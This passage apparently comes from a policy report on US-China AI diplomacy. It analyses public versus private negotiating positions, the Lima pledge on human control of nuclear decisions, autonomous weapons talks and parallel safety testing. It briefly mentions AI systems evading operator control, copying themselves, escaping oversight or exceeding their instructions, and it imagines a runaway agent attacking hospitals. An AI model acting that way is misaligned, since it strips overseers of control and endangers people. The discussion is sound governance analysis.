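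No comparable account has emerged from inside the 2026 meetings. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the morning after the New York talks that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal. Three days later, China's own list included the channel. Beijing had agreed, but outsiders do not know who made the decision, how readily, or what He Lifeng's team asked for in return.

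US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, Caixin reported. That was a clear change from Geneva, and it may mean Beijing is now willing to discuss AI risk separately from its grievance about chips. Or Beijing may have raised the grievance in other talks instead, since Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that same week.

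## Why public and private positions differ, and which to believe

In the talks of 2026, American officials seem to have been more cooperative in private than in public. The evidence on Chinese officials, most of it from 2023 and 2024, mostly suggests that they were less cooperative in private. Political scientists have explanations for both patterns, but they disagree about whether public or private statements deserve more trust. They developed their theories for wars and trade negotiations, so applying them to AI takes some care.

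### Negotiating at two tables

At a summit in Bonn in 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed with apparent reluctance to American demands that he stimulate his country's economy. The political scientist Robert Putnam writes in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that Schmidt favoured the policy but would have struggled to get it past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank on his own. Only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed".

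In Putnam's explanation, a negotiator sits at two tables, one with the foreign counterpart and the other with the legislators, agencies, companies and voters at home. A deal has to satisfy the people at both. Putnam calls approval at home "ratification", whether it takes a formal vote or just the consent of a ministry that could otherwise block the deal. The deals that people at home would approve make up the negotiator's "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

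Schmidt hid his willingness from the people at home, so his private position was the true one. But a private statement can also be a tactic to mislead the other side. A negotiator who says "I'd like to accept, but I could never get it through at home" may win a better offer, and a British diplomat whom Putnam quotes calls such complaints the natural way to open a tough negotiation.

*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that American officials had planned to avoid the subject of data centres at the G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, because it was dividing voters before the midterm elections and because Chinese representatives were in the audience. Before the meeting, a White House official had said that the United States would press other countries not to create new regulators for AI, but the administration was itself still debating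 whether to create one, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers.

Chinese negotiators also need approval at home, because ratification need not be democratic. Putnam's example is the Japanese military, which had a special say over a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the party leadership could each block a deal on AI. But Putnam thinks diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less convincing when they cite domestic pressure. If a Chinese official says Beijing could never accept foreign testers, an American listener will probably take this as the leadership's own refusal.

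### A worked example

Suppose China offers to make its companies pass a hacking test before they publish a frontier model's weights. In return, it wants the United States to license advanced chips for sale to China, and the two sides must agree on how many. The figures in this example are invented, but a "chips for safety" trade did fail in 2024.

| Deal | Chips per year | Could Beijing ratify it? | Could Washington ratify it? | Washington, after the president publicly rules out more than 250,000 | Washington, after he publicly rules out any chips for safety promises |
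|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 100,000 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 300,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E | 400,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| F | 500,000 | Yes | No | No | No |

At first, both governments could ratify C, D or E. China would refuse A and B because they restrain its companies for too little in return. U.S. security officials and Congress would block F.

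The president's first public line leaves only C, the best of the three for the United States, which is why leaders take hard lines. His second leaves nothing that both sides could ratify, so the talks fail even though each government would have preferred C, D or E to no deal. Putnam's own diagram also shows that a party can get a better bargain by shrinking its win-set a little, but that no bargain is possible if it shrinks the win-set further.

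Two moderate red lines can block a deal as effectively as one extreme one. If the president rules out more than 250,000 chips while Beijing tells its own public that it will accept no fewer than 300,000, each government would still accept some deals, but no deal would satisfy both. Both governments may fail to notice this in time. Putnam writes that even the allies negotiating at Bonn usually misjudged each other's domestic politics.

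Leaders also find it hard to retract a public position. Rallying supporters can change what they will later accept, so a president who would privately have settled for D may find that his supporters won't let him. Win-sets can also grow, because people accept more when having no agreement would hurt them more. A serious attack by a runaway agent on hospitals in both countries might widen both win-sets more than any concession would.

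### Statements that cost something

A public position constrains a leader only if the leader would suffer for abandoning it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled this penalty mathematically and called it audience costs. In his model of a crisis, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down is punished at home, more severely the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Since a bluffing leader would want to avoid that punishment, the other side can infer something about what a leader really wants from a firm public stand. Fearon expects this to work better for democracies, whose leaders face stronger domestic audiences.

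By this logic, Trump's public rejection of a "globalist scheme" to control AI deserves more weight than what Xi said at the White House two days later, because Trump's supporters would notice if he accepted UN inspectors. Xi risked little by saying publicly that AI must always remain under human control, since it is hard to think of anything a Chinese company could do that would clearly break that principle. His remark sounded more cooperative than Trump's, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took it as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, but Roytburg points out that it closely echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

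Fearon's theory concerns threats in military crises and applies to promises about technology only by analogy. Even in crises since 1945, researchers looking for audience costs found hardly any clear cases, perhaps because leaders avoid committing themselves so plainly. Reiter (2025) argues that governments generally prefer flexible policies to binding themselves. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump announced in Shenzhen fit this argument well, since outsiders cannot tell what would violate them. Autocrats may also be more accountable to an audience than Fearon's contrast implies, because senior party figures can punish them.

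*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) argues that a private threat can work as well as a public one. Both the government that makes the threat and the one that receives it have a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible, but the recipient can give way without humiliation. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada.

Some cooperation between the two governments may be invisible from outside. For example, Washington might privately threaten new sanctions unless a Chinese company delays publishing a model that is unusually good at hacking. Beijing could hardly comply if the threat were public, but in private it could order the delay and describe it as extra safety testing. Outsiders would see what looked like a voluntary Chinese decision.

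Kurizaki's theory is about threats. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, writes about private reassurances. She argues that an enemy can believe them because they are risky to give. If a leader has strong opponents at home, the enemy can hurt that leader by publishing what was said. One of her two cases is Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972. Many of Nixon's own supporters backed Taiwan, so Beijing could have embarrassed him badly by revealing the assurances. The other case is the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo accord in 1993.

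A private American promise to loosen the chip controls would pass this test, because publishing it would anger people in Washington who want to put more pressure on China. Bessent's proposal for an incident channel gave Beijing nothing damaging to leak, since he described it to reporters the same evening.

Fearon and Yarhi-Milo both look for the harm a statement could bring its speaker, although their advice seems opposite. Fearon considers public statements, which the audience has already heard, while Yarhi-Milo considers private ones that might reach it later. A speaker who can safely deny a statement faces neither risk. Deniability therefore lets people speak freely in the unofficial dialogues but also makes what they say less credible.

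### Perhaps the officials just disagree

In these theories, a leader manages the gap between public and private positions. But the gap may only reflect who happened to be speaking. Putnam himself says that in his field "the state" should take a plural verb, because the people at the top of a government disagree on nearly every important issue.

The Trump administration was "openly divided" over how hard to press China on AI technology, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Divide On China Policy Breaks Into Public View* (2026). Days before the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that one of his advisers wanted friendship with China and another a "blowup". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that Bessent had accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of refusing to act against a Singapore company suspected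 of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It also relays a report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue tighter controls, and that Lutnick had objected that they would start a trade war.

Bessent both proposed the incident channel and wanted tougher chip controls. Those positions are consistent, but they make "cooperative" and "hostile" poor labels for the two camps. Curi describes a second rivalry, between the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office, over who sets AI policy. A White House spokesperson called that account "fake news".

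Disagreement explains much of the gap between American public and private positions more simply than a hidden strategy does. The same may be true in China, where disagreement would be harder to detect. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* says that few Chinese AI experts now dare to contradict national policy openly. An expert who disagrees will say so only in private, and a foreign listener could easily mistake that view for the government's real position.

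### From private willingness to agreement

People who come home encouraged from closed meetings often reason roughly as follows:

1. Officials are more cooperative in private than in public.
2. What officials say in private is more sincere.
3. Therefore the two governments are closer to an agreement than their public statements suggest.

The premise that officials are more cooperative in private than in public is only half true of the AI talks. It fits the American officials who explored an emergency channel before Washington had announced anything, but not the Chinese officials who reportedly dismissed the subject of runaway AI in Geneva. Governments can have good reasons to sound more cooperative in public, and Project Syndicate notes that both Washington and Beijing want the rest of the world to see them in dialogue.

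The second premise doesn't account for how useful it is to be pleasant. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging, with Trump praising their "very special relationship". Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced new limits on exports of advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry had called them economic coercion. Putnam offers a strategic explanation for such warmth. A popular leader can get more deals ratified, so each negotiator gains from improving the other's standing at home. Praise carries even less political risk in private, where no voter can object to it.

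The second premise still has some support. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) lists several ways in which private talk between adversaries can carry information even when speaking requires no sacrifice. One is reputation, since a diplomat who bluffs too often can no longer make credible threats. Bessent and He Lifeng meet repeatedly, so each has some reason not to be caught lying. The political scientist Eric Min, who has used computational methods to study crisis diplomacy, also stresses the importance of private channels. White House assessments of foreign governments have tended to rely more on precise private messages than on noisy public statements, though the private messages may be clearer without being more honest. Those governments' actions mattered more to the assessments than either kind of statement.

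Min also warns about talks that start at the top, with Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un in mind. He argues that higher-level conversations are less likely to stay private and that leaders posture more in them. The AI dialogue came out of presidential summits, so a remark one president attributes to the other deserves less weight than what working-level staff have settled.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if people at home would accept what the officials are willing to offer. Putnam distinguishes between choosing to break an agreement and being unable to keep it, which he calls involuntary defection. He mentions a trade of American arms for hostages that Washington and Tehran both seem to have wanted, but it collapsed as soon as it became public.

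An American promise on AI could fail in several ways. Project Syndicate points to recent Supreme Court decisions suggesting that computer code may count as protected speech, in which case a court could strike down limits on releasing a model. Lutnick's reported resistance shows that the department responsible for carrying out a president's order may not comply, and Bessent's side of the same dispute would resist a promise to loosen the controls. Keeping the terms secret for longer would not solve the problem, because a Tufts University event report on secret diplomacy notes that people left uninformed for too long may feel blindsided by a deal, and ratification can then falter.

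An offer that nobody can defend at home may therefore be worthless, however sincere. It may even do harm if the other side makes real concessions in return.

Bonn is the best counterexample. Schmidt's private willingness led to a deal, and the governments carried out almost everything they had promised. He had allies at home who wanted the same policy but could not have won without foreign pressure. An American official who wants compulsory testing of frontier models might hope to use a promise to Beijing in the same way. But Putnam thinks foreign pressure is more likely to backfire when the public sees its source as an adversary. A testing rule would therefore be harder to pass if China had asked for it.

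In the talks, private willingness has slowly led to small results. The presidents discussed AI guardrails in May, but Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that as of September 19 they had signed nothing and the chips Washington had licensed for China were not moving either. Five days later the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The channel was predictable from the private contacts, and the absence of limits on developers was predictable from Trump's speeches. Private signals have been the better guide to agreements that require little of either country, while public statements have been the better guide to anything that needs consent at home.

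### Signs of a sincere position

A government that means to keep an agreement has to prepare for it, for instance by hiring duty officers for an incident line or telling companies what they must report. These steps cost money and annoy people, so a government that only wants to look cooperative will tend to put them off. Neither the United States nor China has publicly announced such steps for the incident channel.

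Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a government that plans something hostile while appearing friendly has to watch its own officials and restrict what they tell each other, which makes its policies worse. If a government finds secrets hard to keep, the absence of any sign of hostile plans is therefore mildly reassuring. This helps Beijing judge Washington, where news of the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models soon reached the press. It helps Washington much less, because so little leaks from Beijing.

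Sending engineers to talks, and not only diplomats, suggests that a government is serious about cooperating, because it takes them away from other work and risks revealing sensitive information. Engineers can discuss specifics such as which tests a model failed, while diplomats can exchange views on loss of control of AI for years without committing anyone to anything. A government might still send engineers to collect intelligence, so their presence would be more convincing if they answered questions as well as asking them.

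Both governments included the incident channel in their September lists. China's list did not include the name "super intelligence", although the White House said, in a statement reported by CBS News, that both leaders had accepted it. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the guardrails announced in Shenzhen, which have no public text.

Officials are more believable when they urge their own colleagues to accept a burden, because doing so gains them little with foreigners. By this test, the most convincing evidence that Washington takes AI risks seriously is the report that Bessent advised colleagues to have the government review new models before release. For Beijing, it is Xi's January warning to the party leadership about loss of control, though he was speaking of future technologies in general. Neither remark, as reported, concerned an agreement with the other country.

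## Human control over nuclear and autonomous weapons

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved a sentence about nuclear weapons that is still the closest thing the two countries have to a shared presidential commitment on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders "affirmed" the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording except that the leaders "stressed" this need.

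The sentence doesn't mention AI, but both governments put it in a paragraph about AI, which makes clear that the alternative to human control would be control by AI. The American paragraph ends by adding that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing's readout omitted this line, but three and a half hours later a spokesperson included a version of it in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). China had therefore accepted the broader line too, though it is so general that it would be hard to break.

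### How the negotiations went

The idea was fairly new even in Washington. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast with two former Biden officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. Pentagon colleagues found this weird and asked why anyone would do that. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, still included the promise, committing the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

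Jake Sullivan proposed in June 2023 that other nuclear powers accept a similar rule, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The United States hoped for progress with China at the Woodside summit that November but made none. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* considers the goal too ambitious at the time, since the two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other. China also had little to gain. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) points out that Washington had already bound itself, so Beijing could see the proposal as an attempt to coax it into a promise without offering anything new in return.

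Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American commitment. The AI talks in Geneva that month probably did little to help, since they probably did not touch on nuclear decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In September, China declined to endorse a Seoul conference declaration that included human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later it accepted the Lima sentence.

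When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan answered in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps". The difference in wording probably explains part of the change. The Seoul text used the American formula and covered every action critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Xi may also have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president rather than at a conference hosted by an American ally.

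Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says getting the same sentence into both governments' readouts was a win, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". Sullivan did call it an agreement, though it is only a political pledge.

### What each side gave up

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing by affirming human control over the decision to use them, because its own policy had gone further since 2022. There is no public evidence that China was planning to automate that decision either.

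The agreement had diplomatic drawbacks for China. McGuire says Beijing is rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy. In June 2024 the deputy secretary of state, Kurt Campbell, was still complaining that it was reluctant to discuss its arsenal, according to The Washington Times (2024). RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) cites an estimate that the arsenal had grown from about 410 warheads to about 500 in a year. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so China's agreement with Washington revealed a difference with Moscow. Sullivan says this is partly why the negotiation took more than a year. Russia may have its own interest in the matter because it inherited a Soviet system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, designed to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed. McGuire says no other country has automated its nuclear decisions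 in this way.

The pledge was a case of harmony on weapons and involved a small amount of real cooperation on diplomacy. It has also outlasted Sullivan's time in office. Sullivan said he had no assurance that Trump's team would keep it, but Vaddi reports that a Pentagon spokesperson has since confirmed that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Warnings, options and execution

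Before a president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sensors indicate an attack, officers judge whether it is real, and staff prepare a list of responses. The Lima sentence covers only the president's decision. McGuire thinks reading it as a ban on AI in the whole system would be badly wrong, since he expects AI to be very useful for detecting attacks. Vaddi can imagine a model that combines intelligence faster than people can and recommends which targets to leave out.

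Suppose one model estimates a 97% probability that missiles are on their way and another ranks three responses. The president has five minutes and picks the top-ranked response. Both governments have kept their commitment, because a human made the decision. But the president had no independent way to check either model, so an error in the warning would have led directly to the launch order. The 2022 American policy is better on this point because it requires a human in the steps that inform the decision, though it doesn't specify what the human must do.

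The sentence also does not cover what happens after the order is given. Vaddi describes a future president approving a general plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and attack the targets by themselves. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats the pledge as evidence of a consensus against machines replacing human judgment in "the authorization or execution" of launches, but the two presidents did not agree to anything about execution.

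All five main nuclear powers except Russia have now made statements of this kind. Participants in a workshop reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) found no shared understanding of what the statements mean in practice. Congress has since gone into more detail than either president. According to Vaddi, it encouraged the Pentagon to use AI to combine sensor data, but asked for "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions, which would include those of a regional commander as well as the president. No comparable Chinese rule is public. Yuan (2026), a review of Chinese thinking on military AI, describes generative AI as a core support for producing the information commanders use to make decisions. The pledge does not cover this use. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*,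 find both countries opaque about what AI already does in their nuclear systems.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Two years after Lima, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a much broader agreement. On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. In the same answer, he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". His third version, a little later, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported.

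These versions would have very different effects. American warships and missile batteries can already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a human decision. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would mean Trump had promised to change how the navy defends its ships, and he probably would not have left that announcement to the Treasury. If the promise covers only major operations, it requires little, because no government is known to be planning to let software start a war.

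Bessent made the agreement public in a television interview, and no text of it has been published. In its account of the summit, China referred only to keeping AI under human control, as Xi had since July. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

An unwritten agreement can have legal force. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But nobody disputed what the minister had said, because he had written it down himself. One American official has publicly given three versions of the Shenzhen understanding, and no Chinese official has given any. If a Chinese drone picked its own target next year, Washington could not cite any wording that Beijing had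 accepted. The understanding might still help the two sides begin negotiating that wording, and it gives officials in both capitals a presidential remark to cite when their militaries object.

The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they meant the same thing in Shenzhen, their governments could easily put one sentence in both readouts, as the two governments did in Lima.

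### Military AI declarations since 2023

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices for armed forces. These include testing, trained operators, oversight by senior officials and a way to switch off systems that do not work as intended. The first version also had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, which Washington removed before relaunching the text that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

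| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Published | Published |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
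| Understanding on military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | No published text |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Accepted | Accepted |

None of these texts is binding. China accepted the general appeal in The Hague but declined Seoul's more specific text, while the United States under Biden accepted both. In Spain in 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, did not. They seem to have had different reasons. The American decision fits the Trump administration's wider withdrawal from such texts, while China's continued the position it had taken in Seoul.

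### Geneva and the ban China would accept

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are the only talks on this list that might lead to a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

Before the November 2026 conference, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to finish within one year. A UN resolution on the subject won the votes of 163 countries on October 29. Russia and the United States tried to block binding rules, according to *UN Autonomous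 Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Early on November 21, after Russia had objected through an all-night session, the conference settled for a weaker mandate. Governments are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Experts have two years to draft it. Governments had discussed the subject for more than a decade without opening formal treaty negotiations, so the mandate is a modest step forward. But because it requires consensus, Russia or the United States can still insist that the instrument be voluntary.

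Washington has been open about its reasons. McGuire says a simple ban on fully autonomous weapons is probably not militarily viable, because armed forces will come to need them. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* notes that a senior official can waive this requirement.

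China sounds more favourable to a treaty. Its UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that the world must ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2018 China had told the Geneva talks that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Its position paper that year gave such weapons five characteristics:

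- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the definition, and hardly any army would want one that did. Commanders have no use for a weapon that nobody can stop, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians. An autonomous drone that attacks only tanks and can be recalled would be outside the ban. China repeated the five characteristics in 2022, when it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, to be prohibited, and acceptable ones, to be regulated.

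China can therefore support a ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that anyone is likely to build. Kania (2020) described Chinese work on robotics, swarms and other weapons advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized". In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The United States openly refuses a broad ban, but the ban China supports is so narrow that the two positions differ little in practice for an army that wants autonomous drones.

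### Three hard cases

Much of the disagreement is about what "human control" means. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. People control a system if they can direct or stop it, either beforehand or while it runs. They oversee it by setting policy and reviewing what happened afterwards. Diplomatic texts rarely make this distinction, and three situations show why it matters.

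A low-flying supersonic missile might appear over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in under half a minute. A sailor who must confirm the target, ask permission and press a button may be too late. The Patriot, an American land-based system, therefore has a mode in which it intercepts missiles automatically, and CNAS (2022) made the same point about shipboard defences. People exercise control earlier, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, where to use it and against what kinds of object. This seems acceptable at sea, where a fast object heading for a warship is rarely harmless, but it is riskier near an airport. A rule against all autonomous fire would leave the ship exposed to such missiles, so a useful rule would limit where and for how long crews may use the mode.

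If an enemy jams the link to a drone sent to destroy a particular radar, the drone could return home, attack the radar as planned or look for another target. Returning keeps a human in control but abandons the mission. If the drone attacks the radar, it carries out a decision that a person made, though civilians may have arrived since. If it chooses a new target, nobody has judged that target, and the only human decision was the launch. Armies still have a strong reason to let drones choose new targets, because an enemy could otherwise defeat a whole fleet with jammers. Bessent's broadest version would presumably forbid this, unless launching the drone counts as being "involved". China's definition would allow it as long as the drone distinguished military targets from civilian ones.

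Suppose a model proposes 300 targets a day, and an officer approves each one after 20 seconds, refusing none in a month. Every version of the Shenzhen understanding would permit this because a human is involved, and so would China's definition. But the officer contributes little beyond formal approval. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen, and a Pentagon advisory board later found that operators had been trained to trust the software. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that shorter decision times make such trust more likely.

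The officer's case is the most troubling of the three because a record of the approvals would look like perfect compliance. Better evidence of control would be how often officers refuse, how long they take to decide and whether they can see anything besides the machine's summary. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was able to judge independently of the machine in 1983, when his computers reported five American missiles. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that a real attack would be so small and ground radar did not confirm it.

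The two governments don't yet share a vocabulary for these questions. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University produced separate American and Chinese glossaries. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American terms, and that no joint glossary existed.

### A proposal from Brookings and Fudan

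Two participants in that dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in September 2026, two weeks before the Washington summit. Sisson wrote the American part of Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Jiang wrote the Chinese part. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes both proposals.

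Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country attacked could not tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same term to justify different degrees of autonomy.

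Their lists overlap on autonomous cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, so this is the obvious place to start. Human control also has few drawbacks here, because an attack on a rival's nuclear network takes long preparation and no commander needs to launch one within seconds. McGuire argues similarly that the president should keep the initial nuclear decision, because removing the human would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit.

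Human control is harder to require in cyber defence. Jiang describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes that reaction for an attack and responds before anyone understands what happened. A rule about who may start an attack does not settle whether an automatic defensive response counts as one. Neither country would want to wait for an officer's approval while an intruder was inside its networks, so they would have to agree on which responses a machine may make without it. Blocking the intruder's traffic seems safe enough to allow, unlike breaking into the server it came from.

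Breaking Defense (2025) suggests extending the Lima sentence to other nuclear powers and telling officials to work out how to implement and verify it. Britain and France would have little difficulty agreeing because they have already made their own commitments, but Russia would be hard to persuade. Verification would require each country to reveal something about how its forces use AI, which Vaddi calls a well-kept secret. Software is also difficult to inspect.

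Neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals by mid-September. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles both AI and nuclear weapons, so its officials could take up the proposals. The US government divides these issues among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, while the Treasury, which has no authority over weapons, leads the official AI dialogue.

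## Shared testing and safety rules without a treaty

Most of the work that makes an AI model safer happens inside one country, where a company tests the model and a regulator decides what to require. Sheehan (2026) builds on this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks mutually binding agreements with real penalties are probably impossible for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each government would keep developing the technology and reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

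The two sides would still warn each other of new threats and compare ways of finding and limiting dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading a human operator's control. The official dialogue would handle sensitive matters, and unofficial dialogues would cover the rest. Sheehan thinks Americans have more to teach about frontier safety research, while Chinese officials have more to teach about regulating AI in practice. Each side would also explain its rules, because leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume it has none.

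None of this requires either side to believe the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", American officials can ask how they test for it, and Sheehan says the answers often make clear whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. This is a reasonable way to judge the officials, but less useful for judging the companies they regulate. It also depends on governments sending people who know the subject, which American attendees say China failed to do in Geneva in 2024. Sheehan would walk away if Beijing offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession could solve a hard technical problem.

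### What 44 policy documents have in common

Sharing information is easier if both countries worry about the same things. To find out whether they do, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They took government texts from a database of digital policy and a report on AI safety in China, and added company white papers and papers accompanying new models. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

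Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 relevant passages with a type of risk or a method of governance, using a list adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences in their grades by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" when nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" when there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" when most of the evidence pointed to different views or emphases.

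| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-made content; model evaluations; tests that imitate an attacker |
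| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are on points that hardly any government would dispute. The most important one for frontier models is dangerous capabilities, but the two countries use similar wording for different concerns. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In his 2023 order, President Biden asked how much a model would help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon, beyond what the internet already offers. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss chemicals and still fail the American one if a persistent user could get around the refusal.

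American and Chinese documents differ in a similar way on outside audits. American documents treat an independent auditor as desirable in itself, while Alibaba's white paper suggests one for companies that can't do the assessment themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese texts about models that copy themselves or escape oversight, but American texts discuss these risks far more.

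The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers did not calculate how consistently they had labelled passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump has since revoked. A government can also publish a rule it never applies, and the documents have changed a good deal since the comparison. The grades are therefore more useful for choosing topics for a meeting than for measuring how close the two countries are.

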